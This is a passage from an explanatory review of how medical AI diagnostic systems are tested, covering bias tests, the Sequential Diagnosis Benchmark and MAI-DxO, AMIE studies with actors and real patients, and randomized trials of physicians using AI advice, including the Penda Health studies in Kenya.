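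OpenEvidence carried out the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers did not work for the company. Of 12,000 physicians invited, 149 completed the survey, and about half of them had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence still led among physicians without an account, but by a smaller margin. GPT-5.5's answers were usually the shorter of the two, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, so length may partly explain its poor result.

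In each study, the questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians may ask a chatbot different questions than they ask a reference tool. But this can't fully explain the results, because the physicians in their study also preferred OpenEvidence on questions from HealthBench, where it had trailed badly in the NYU study. The NYU team scored those answers with a panel of models, while Feng's team had physicians choose between pairs of answers. The teams also tested different versions of some systems. A hospital choosing a tool would learn more from a blinded comparison on its own clinicians' questions than from either ranking.

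### Changing only the patient's background

A model can have a good average score and still treat similar patients differently. To test for this, researchers keep the medical facts of a case the same and change only who the patient is. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, each in 32 versions. One version had no social details, and each of the others placed the patient in a group defined, for example, by race, income, housing or sexual orientation.

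The models' recommendations changed with the description of the patient. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as physicians considered justified. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients described as wealthy.

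The design is strong because each case serves as its own comparison, so researchers can detect unequal treatment without agreeing on one correct plan. Some differences are justified, though. If Mrs. Doyle were homeless, her physician should still order the CT scan but might reasonably keep her in the hospital longer or arrange her apixaban differently. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which recommendations should stay the same. Real records also rarely state a patient's background as plainly as these cases did, and the models tested are no longer current. Measuring the size of the effect today would require a new test.

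### Old models in new papers

Published results nearly always describe models that their makers have since replaced. Brodeur and colleagues released their first results for o1-preview in 2024, and *Science* published the final paper in April 2026. By then, as they note, OpenAI had replaced the model with o3, which had newer successors. The best model in the Finnish study also dates from 2024. Benchmark results can appear faster, and Nananukul and Kejriwal published theirs in November 2026 after running the tests in September. Some products change without a visible version number, so Feng and colleagues could identify the OpenEvidence system they tested only by the date.

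Scores on most of these tests have risen, so an old score can often be treated as a minimum for newer models, but there are exceptions. On BRIDGE, Llama 4 Scout scored 35.1 without examples, compared with 39.9 for the older Llama 3.3 70B. It is even less safe to assume that an old error rate applies to a new model, which may make fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another.

Findings about the cases stay useful longer than findings about a particular model. A weak answer key stays weak whichever model is tested, and a physician's score on a set of cases remains a useful comparison as long as the cases stay private. A pattern that appears in many unrelated models is also more likely to hold for the next one. All twelve models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested were less accurate without the answer options, so a hospital should expect a new model to lose some accuracy too, though it would have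 to run the test to learn how much.

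## Tests in which the model must gather the information

Most test cases supply the findings, although gathering them is much of a diagnostician's work. Including Mrs. Doyle's CT scan in a case even gives the model a hint, because physicians scan the lung arteries mainly when they suspect a clot. ER-Reason and similar tests reveal a case in steps, but the model still receives every finding in an order someone else chose.

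When a model has to request each finding, researchers can also measure whether it requests the right ones, how much those requests cost and whether it stops at a sensible point. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that evaluations that provide all the information at the start can hide serious faults, such as sticking to an early hypothesis or ordering medical tests indiscriminately.

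### Abdominal cases from MIMIC

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built an early test of this kind from 2,400 real abdominal cases in the MIMIC hospital database. The models had to request examinations and tests before naming a diagnosis, and they did badly. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists failures in diagnosis, in following guidelines and in interpreting laboratory results. The models' answers also changed with the amount and order of the information.

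Sensitivity to the order of test results is a serious fault in a hospital, where results arrive whenever the laboratory finishes them. Mrs. Doyle's chance of having a clot is the same whether her troponin result comes back before or after her X-ray. However, the models predate July 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about current models.

Later models did much better on a similar task. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, summarizes an experiment by Ferber and colleagues with 574 MIMIC cases covering eight diagnoses. Their system, which used GPT-4o and o1-preview, worked inside a simulated hospital record and decided for itself what to request. On 311 of the cases, it diagnosed 87.8 percent correctly, compared with 78.1 percent for ten physicians. It also requested 53.5 percent of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3 percent for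 the physicians.

A gap of 30 cases in 311 is unlikely to be due to chance. But the patients' side of the conversation came from their discharge summaries, which physicians write once they know the diagnosis. A simulated patient built from such a summary may mention the symptom that points to the diagnosis more readily than the real patient did. The test also covered only eight diagnoses, a narrow range. Both the system and the physicians often got the answer right without requesting all the relevant information, which could be efficiency or luck.

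### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, converted 304 consecutive CPC cases from 2017 to 2025 into interactive ones. A model or a physician can take the test, which works as follows:

1. The test-taker reads a summary of two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever, failing lungs, shadows on his chest images and an unusually high share of red cells in his blood.
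2. The test-taker can ask about the history or examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis. The diagnosis is final and ends the case.
3. A gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini with the whole case file, answers each request. It refuses vague orders such as "blood work," does not interpret results, and reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis only if the test-taker orders the exact test for it.
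4. A cost estimator adds up the price of the tests and visits.
5. A judge, OpenAI's o3, compares the diagnosis with the published one on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would stay largely the same.

The judge's scale is stricter than a Bond score in one respect, because the test-taker gets only one answer. Diagnosing Mrs. Doyle's lung clot as a leg clot would probably score 3 and fail, because the disease is of the right kind but in the wrong place. Physicians checked the judge on 112 diagnoses and disagreed with it on five, four of which they thought it had judged too strictly.

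A language model prices each test by matching it to a billing code, and the code to a large US health system's 2023 price list. Consecutive questions count as one visit, which costs $300 and ends when the test-taker orders a test. Suppose a test-taker questions Mrs. Doyle, orders a $50 troponin test, then thinks to ask about recent operations and orders a $1,200 CT scan. The bill is $300 + $50 + $300 + $1,200, or $1,850. Asking about operations during the first visit would have saved $300. The rule rewards thorough questioning, but it makes a forgotten question more expensive than many blood tests, while a physician on a ward can ask it at almost no cost.

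### How MAI-DxO divides the work

Microsoft also built a system to take the test, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). One language model plays five physicians with different instructions:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best tell those diagnoses apart.
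- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would add little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. In the budgeted version, the panel receives the estimated price of its orders and can cancel them. In the ensemble version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses among their answers.

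字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on MAI-DxO, describes a patient with months of falls, weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation with several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

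### Accuracy and cost

*Science* published the peer-reviewed version of the study on October 22, 2026. The table compares its results on the 304 CPC cases with those in the 2025 preprint. The costs are averages per case.

| Test-taker | 2025 preprint | October 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 19.9%, $2,963 | 22% |
| Physicians with references | Not tested | 36%, $4,725 |
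| Single model | o3: 78.6%, $7,850 | GPT-5: 78.9%, $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | o3: 81.9%, $4,735 | GPT-5: 83.2%, $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO, budgeted | o3: 79.9%, $2,396 | 80.9%, $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | o3: 85.5%, $7,184 | – |

The physicians in the preprint attempted only the 56 newest cases. This probably didn't bias the comparison in the models' favor, since the models tended to do better on those cases than on the full set.

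Most of the lead over physicians comes from the underlying model. GPT-5 alone scored 43 points higher than physicians with references, and the panel of roles added another 4 points, or 13 cases. The panel had a clearer benefit for cost, cutting GPT-5's by about a third. The budgeted version cut it by almost three-quarters and still got six more cases right than GPT-5 alone. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel. In the preprint, the average gain was 11 points, but o3's gain of 3 points without the ensemble was not statistically significant.

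IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the system costs a third to a half as much as physicians. The budgeted version costs less than half as much as physicians with references, but the version that produced the headline 83 percent figure costs 15 percent more than those physicians.

The paper also includes a second set of cases, from 325 emergency patients with more ordinary illnesses. MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on these cases and physicians scored 47 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

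### Physicians without their usual resources

In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft announced that MAI-DxO was more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The 21 physicians in the comparison could not use search engines, other online sources or language models. Nori and colleagues banned these because anyone searching for the symptoms might have found the published case. But physicians look things up every day, so a test that forbids it measures memory as much as skill.

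The *Science* paper largely settles the objection that the physicians lacked references. References raised their accuracy from 22 to 36 percent, so the model was 2.3 times as accurate as they were, rather than about four times. The original claim was therefore inflated, but a lack of references can't explain the remaining gap of 47 percentage points.

The choice of physicians may explain more. Those in the preprint were all generalists, and the *Science* comparison did not include specialist teams either, though hospitals usually refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues reply that no single physician could master the full range of these cases, and they ask whether a model should be compared with one doctor or with all the doctors in a hospital. This explains why the generalists scored low, but it also means that the 36 percent doesn't represent the care these patients would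 get and is more relevant to a remote clinic with no specialist to call.

Limited effort may also have lowered the physicians' scores in the preprint. They averaged 36 cases each, spent about 12 minutes per case, and had no patient depending on their answers. But even the best physician scored 41 percent, below GPT-4o's 49 percent.

### Hard cases and healthy patients

The system still led physicians by 33 points on the emergency cases. This is a good reply to the objection that CPC cases are unusually difficult, and that a system that excels at them might do badly with ordinary illnesses. But Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that the orchestrator's gains were limited on emergency cases, so a hospital might get most of the benefit from a single model.

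The physicians in the Microsoft study scored 47 percent, while two internists in the Boston emergency study scored 70 and 79 percent at admission. The internists could list five diagnoses and read the clinicians' notes, whereas the Microsoft study's physicians could give only one answer and had to request the information. The gap suggests that much of the score depends on the test format.

Every CPC patient has a disease to find, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. A test-taker who keeps ordering tests until one is abnormal is penalized only for what the tests cost. In practice, such over-testing harms people who have nothing seriously wrong. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one abnormal result is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). Some of those results would lead to scans or biopsies.

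Nori and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they also acknowledge that price doesn't capture pain, risk or waiting time. The emergency cases don't fill the gap, because the benchmark still scores each one by whether the test-taker finds an expected diagnosis. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with independent assessments by physicians. A sample of ordinary patients should include some who need no further tests.

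### Invented test results

Test-takers often request a test that the real patient never had. In early trials, the gatekeeper returned a message that the result was not available, which revealed that the real physicians had not ordered that test. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper generate a plausible result that fits the rest of the case, without marking it as invented.

Because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, a result it invents could give the diagnosis away. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, including both real and invented results, and flagged eight as potentially problematic. After discussion, they concluded that none had leaked the diagnosis. With no leaks in 508 replies, the true rate is probably below 0.7 percent. The physicians in the study made about 14 requests per case, so up to 10 percent of cases could contain a leak if leaks occur independently.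 Even if every leak produced a correct answer, that would not account for the model's lead. The physicians also used the same gatekeeper, so leaks could have helped them too.

Realism is a harder problem, because the patient never had the test and there is no real result to compare with the invented one. Real tests produce false positives and irrelevant findings, such as Mrs. Doyle's nodule. A gatekeeper asked for a result consistent with a clot might well leave out a finding like that. If invented results are tidier than real ones, unnecessary tests will seem less misleading than they are.

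Memorization is less of a worry for the preprint because its system did about as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones, and most of the newest cases date from after the models' training cutoffs. These cases become a weaker check with each new model, since later training data may include both the cases and articles about the benchmark.

### Conversations with patient-actors

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) gets its information from people, not from a gatekeeper that answers in clinical language and never misunderstands a question. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Tu and colleagues based their test on the objective structured clinical examination, in which medical trainees see a series of actors with scripted illnesses. Actors played 159 scenarios and held text conversations with AMIE and with primary care physicians, without knowing which was which.

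The researchers scored the list of diagnoses by top-k accuracy and rated the conversations with instruments that medical educators already used for people:

- The General Medical Council's patient questionnaire records the patient's view of the consultation.
- Parts of PACES, a practical examination for physicians, cover how well the doctor handles the patient's concerns and protects the patient's welfare.
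- A rubric of best practices in patient-centered communication covers how well the doctor builds a relationship.

Google's researchers later repeated the design with other kinds of consultation. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives these results:

| Consultation | Physicians compared | Measure | Physicians | AMIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (*Nature*, 2025) | 20 | Top-1 accuracy | 66% | 78% |
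| Text only (*Nature*, 2025) | 20 | Top-3 accuracy | 76% | 90% |
| Text with skin photos, electrocardiograms and documents (2026) | 19 | Top-3 accuracy | 68% | 80% |
| Several visits by the same patient (2026) | 21 | Appropriate plan at first visit | 72% | 95% |

The physicians were at a disadvantage because they were not used to consulting by text chat, which favors fast typists. They also could not hear a patient's breathing or see that someone was in pain. The results are good evidence that AMIE can take a useful history in writing, but they overstate its advantage over a physician in the same room. A fairer test would let physicians work by voice and video. In August, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) announced a study of AMIE in live video consultations, though these were still simulated.

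### Real patients in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a Beth Israel Deaconess primary care clinic. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the journal version in October.

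Each patient chatted with AMIE, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, from home up to five days before the visit, while a physician watched by screen sharing. AMIE took a history, checked its summary with the patient and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The clinic's doctor received the transcript, the summary and the list of diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the patient's chart to determine the final diagnosis. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

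AMIE's first diagnosis was exact or very close for 55 patients (56 percent). The right diagnosis was among its first three for 73 patients (about 75 percent) and among its first seven for 88 (90 percent). Eight physicians, working in panels of three and blinded to the source, rated AMIE's and the doctors' lists as similar in quality. AMIE's and the doctors' plans did not clearly differ in safety or appropriateness, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

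AMIE had only the conversation, while the doctors could also examine the patient, so a tie on diagnosis is impressive. But the doctors could read AMIE's list before writing their own, so the two lists are not independent. The same problem affects the accuracy figures. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, and for many minor complaints the "final" diagnosis was the doctor's judgment. If AMIE's list influenced that judgment, it helped determine the diagnosis it was scored against. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, as one would expect if its list had influenced the doctors, though other explanations are possible. Two of the physicians who settled the final diagnoses also scored AMIE's lists against them, and they could see its transcripts while scoring.

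The supervising physicians never had to stop a chat for safety. A stop required an immediate danger, serious distress, potential clinical harm or a patient's request. With 100 patients, the true rate of such events could still be as high as about 4 percent. The preprint reports three occasions when supervisors stepped in for smaller matters, including one in which AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) says supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. It also notes that the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company.

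The patients were also a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, but only 114 people began a chat. Participants needed a computer, a single complaint, and English as their main language, and they could not be pregnant or seeking help for a mental health problem. About half were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits.

### What simulated patients get wrong

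AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 78 percent of consultations with actors but only 56 percent of those with real patients, even though the clinic study used a newer model. The two studies used different cases and scoring, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of using actors, though there are good reasons to expect such an effect.

An actor plays a patient with one illness and knows its story, having learned it from someone who knew the diagnosis. Real patients forget, misjudge what matters and sometimes come for a different reason from the one they gave. In the clinic study, two people had to leave partway through because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint they had booked for, pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Another patient's symptoms disappeared before the appointment, which rarely happens in scripted cases.

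If a chatbot asked Mrs. Doyle about her medicines, she might name the amlodipine but leave out the ibuprofen because she buys it without a prescription. If it asked whether she had been ill recently, she might say no because she doesn't think of her knee replacement as an illness. An actor whose script lists the ibuprofen and the knee replacement would probably mention each at the first relevant question, so the model would get credit for a good history without having to ask follow-up questions.

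Brodeur and colleagues add that real patients vary in how they communicate, how anxious they are, and how well they understand medicine and technology. Patients simulated by a language model may show less of this variation than actors do, because the model tends to answer in complete, cooperative sentences. Developers who refine a system on simulated patients, as AMIE's did, risk tuning it to people who are easy to interview.

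Simulated patients remain necessary for some purposes. A physician and a model can interview the same actor about the same illness, whereas a real patient will tell the story differently the second time. Actors can also portray a heart attack or a suicidal crisis without putting anyone at risk, and the clinic study excluded patients with either. Researchers could make the actors more useful by instructing them to forget certain facts, have a second complaint or hold a mistaken belief about their illness, and then counting how often the physician and the model discover the truth.

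## Whether physicians diagnose better with a model's help

Most hospitals that adopt a diagnostic model will leave the final decision to a physician, so they need to know the gain from assistance, which is the physicians' score with the model minus their score without it. They can't calculate this from the model's own score, because the gain also depends on how physicians use its advice.

Suppose a physician working alone diagnoses 60 of 100 patients correctly. A model is right about 24 of the other 40 patients but wrong about 10 of the 60. If the physician accepts 12 of the 24 useful corrections and switches to the model's wrong diagnosis for 4 of the 10, the physician diagnoses 60 + 12 − 4, or 68, patients correctly. The model alone would have diagnosed 74 correctly, and a physician who always knew when to trust it would have diagnosed 84 correctly.

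### Six unpublished cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their ordinary resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and had an hour for up to six cases. The researchers took the cases from a set of 105 that a landmark study had used to test older diagnostic software. The cases describe real patients and remain unpublished.

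For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two graders scored each answer without knowing whether the physician had GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The estimated gain was 2 points (95 percent confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

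GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 percent, and o1-preview later reached 97 percent on the same cases. The physicians may never have received advice that good, so these scores don't show that they wasted good advice. The researchers had refined a prompt for GPT-4 and gave it each whole case with the questions, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used the chatbot at most once. Answers also earned points for listing many relevant findings, which a model does readily.

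### Treatment decisions

GPT-4 did raise physicians' scores in the trial of treatment decisions, which Goh and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through the five management cases either with GPT-4 or with only ordinary resources. The average score was 43.0 percent with GPT-4 and 35.7 percent without it, an adjusted gain of 6.5 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7 percent, about the same as the physicians who used it.

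The scoring rule may explain much of the contrast with the diagnostic trial. The management rubric did not deduct points for bad answers, so a physician could add GPT-4's suggestions to a list without risking a lower score. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers alone may have raised the scores. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case. The researchers suggest that consulting it led physicians to pause and think. If so, some of the gain might be available without a model.

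### AMIE as an aid on CPC cases

*Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2025, tested an early version of Google's AMIE on 302 CPC cases. Two of 20 clinicians read each case, and each wrote a list of diagnoses unaided. Both then revised their lists using search engines and other standard resources, and one of them, chosen at random, could also question AMIE.

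With search, 44.4 percent of the final lists contained the correct diagnosis among the first ten entries, compared with 51.7 percent with AMIE. AMIE's own lists contained it in 59.1 percent of cases. For unaided clinicians, the paper gives 36.1 percent in one place and 33.6 percent in another. The published counts of diagnoses gained and lost suggest why:

| Cases with the correct diagnosis on the list | Search | AMIE |
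|---|---|---|
| Before help | 109 (36.1%) | 94 (31.1%) |
| Gained with help | 37 | 73 |
| Lost with help | 12 | 11 |
| After help | 134 (44.4%) | 156 (51.7%) |

The 36.1 percent matches the search group's starting point, and 33.6 percent is the average of the two groups, so the AMIE group started 5 points behind. It gained about 21 points, while the search group gained 8. The usual comparison of the final figures, 51.7 and 44.4 percent, probably understates AMIE's benefit.

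AMIE mostly helped clinicians get the correct diagnosis onto the list. The correct diagnosis ranked first about as often with AMIE (25.2 percent of cases) as with search (24.3 percent). Clinicians also wrote slightly longer lists with AMIE (an average of 7.6 entries versus 6.9), which made a match a little more likely. In a puzzling case, a reminder of a disease that nobody had considered can still be very useful, but the physician has to recognize its importance.

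### The average over 42 studies

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a benefit of 0.20 in Hedges' g (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. An updated version covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and found a g of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27), according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

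If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 would move an average physician above about 59 percent of the unaided group. Given the spread of scores that Goh and colleagues assumed when planning their diagnostic trial, the gain would be about 3.6 points. That is well within their interval of −4 to 8, so their result does not contradict the meta-analysis. A simple comparison needs about 325 independent results in each group to detect a g of 0.22 reliably. Each group in the trial had about 120 cases, from only 25 physicians.

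The pooled figure is a poor estimate of how much any particular tool helps, because the benefit varied widely between models and medical fields. Most of the studies were also preprints or took place in simulated settings.

### Certified software that saved time

In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model tool certified for medical use in the European Union. They randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rheumatology cases with the tool or with their usual resources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first in 33.3 percent of cases with the tool and 35.0 percent without it. Physicians averaged 94 seconds per case with the tool and 206 without it.

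The physicians had little to gain from the tool, because on its own it also ranked the correct diagnosis first only 33.3 percent of the time. In the GPT-4 trial, by contrast, the model scored far higher than its users. The correct diagnosis was among the physicians' first three in 49.2 percent of cases with the tool and 39.2 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was also narrow, with three rare or unusual diseases taken from published case reports, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists.

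Saving nearly two minutes would be useful if accuracy stayed the same, but the trial doesn't establish that it did. If we treat the roughly 246 answers as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about 14 points worse with the tool to 10 points better.

In the study described in Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), each physician first answered unaided. Accuracy then rose from 22.2 to 33.3 percent with the AI tool, and about as much with ordinary resources, from 23.3 to 35.0 percent.

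In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after seeing Claude Sonnet 4.5's suggestions. Accuracy rose from 42 to 69 percent among mid-career physicians and from 59 to 83 percent among senior ones. Gains of about 25 points are probably too large to come only from a second look, but the study had no comparison group that reconsidered the cases without the model, so the size of that effect is unknown.

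### Correct advice that physicians do not use

Physicians can fail to benefit from a model because they never ask it the right question, don't notice the answer or don't believe it. In Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, all 22 physicians in the GPT-4 group with surviving transcripts used the model, so failure to use it can't explain the small gain. The researchers suggest training physicians to write better prompts, or giving them software with built-in prompts, but they tested neither in the trial.

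The form of the advice may also matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) compared several formats in radiology and reported that the choice had a large effect. Physicians who saw the model's standard answer scored 5.0 points higher than the control group (95 percent confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw a differential diagnosis scored 2.5 points higher (−4.0 to 9.0), but neither gain is clear because both intervals include zero. A differential diagnosis also leaves the physician to decide which suggestion is right, the step at which AMIE's users gained least.

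### Wrong advice that physicians accept

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. Qazi and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), a randomized trial in Pakistan. All the physicians had training in AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which were free of errors for one group and included deliberate mistakes for the other.

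The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent, and the group with flawed advice scored 14 points lower, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The flawed-advice group's accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. The newsletter attributes the drop to "AI exposure," which is misleading because both groups had AI advice. The trial shows that errors in the advice lowered even trained physicians' scores, but not whether they would have done better without advice.

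Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were correct 82.3 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

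The harm from automation bias depends on how often the system is wrong. In the main part of that experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, and at that rate very experienced readers would be right about 71 percent of the time overall. If only 5 percent were wrong and the readers behaved the same way, they would be right about 80 percent of the time. But physicians may check a more reliable system less often, as some clinicians seem to do when they sign drafts that contain errors. A trial in which many suggestions are wrong can measure how physicians respond to mistakes, but not how much harm a particular product does.

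### A physician's guess can steer the model

A physician can also influence the model's answer. Suppose Mrs. Doyle's physician suspects pneumonia and says so when asking a model for a second opinion. If the model ranks pneumonia first because the physician mentioned it, the physician may mistake the answer for independent confirmation and delay the CT scan.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, from March 2026, measured this effect in simulated exchanges on its 61 journal cases. The researchers gave the models a clinician's list of diagnoses that lacked the correct one and told them to do their own analysis. On average, the models listed the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they saw the case alone. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 model versions.

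Losses varied widely around the average. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing with reasoning set to low or high. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points with it. GPT-4o repeated 78 percent of the potentially fatal next steps the clinician suggested, compared with 11 percent for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning set to high.

When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models' lists included it 20.4 points more often. This increase is less impressive than it sounds, because a model could copy the diagnosis from the clinician's list, and a physician who already has it gains little from seeing it again.

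A physician can avoid the problem by asking for the model's opinion before revealing a guess. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also restored the lost accuracy in the three models tested this way. However, the clinicians in the study followed a script, and real physicians may only hint at the diagnosis they suspect, for example by describing only the findings that fit it.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi clinics

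*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits by real patients to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. Penda gave a randomly chosen half of them AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check the record as the clinician writes. It shows a green mark for no concern, a yellow one for advice, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge.

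To judge errors, 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors (95 percent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 percent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29 percent of visits with the tool and 35 percent without it, and treatment errors in about 49 percent with it and 57 percent without.

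The reviewers agreed poorly on what counted as a diagnostic error (kappa 0.23). Such random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create one. A bigger concern is that the reviewers saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write down more can make the same care look better. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, also funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

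The 16 percent reduction also includes the effect of coaching. In the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and diagnostic errors fell by only 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Penda then made the software faster, had colleagues coach the users and showed each user how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from between 35 and 40 percent to 20 percent. It stayed at about 40 percent in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without displaying them. The 16 percent reduction was measured after these changes began.

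Patients' outcomes did not clearly differ between the two groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the control group. Fewer than 40 percent of patients had follow-up data. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

### The later trial of treatment failure

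Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began the trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main measure was a patient outcome, treatment failure, which meant that within 14 days a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and physicians who did not know the patient's group judged the reported events.

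Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

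The notes improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74, 95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36). But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may have been grading partly GPT-4o's text. The trial found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure and malnutrition.

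Clinicians also left much of the good advice unused. Experts judged 92 percent of 1,000 responses with red alerts to be at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20 percent and partly followed 57 percent. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult in the earlier study, and if they learned from it, that would reduce the difference between the groups.

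### What a trial must measure

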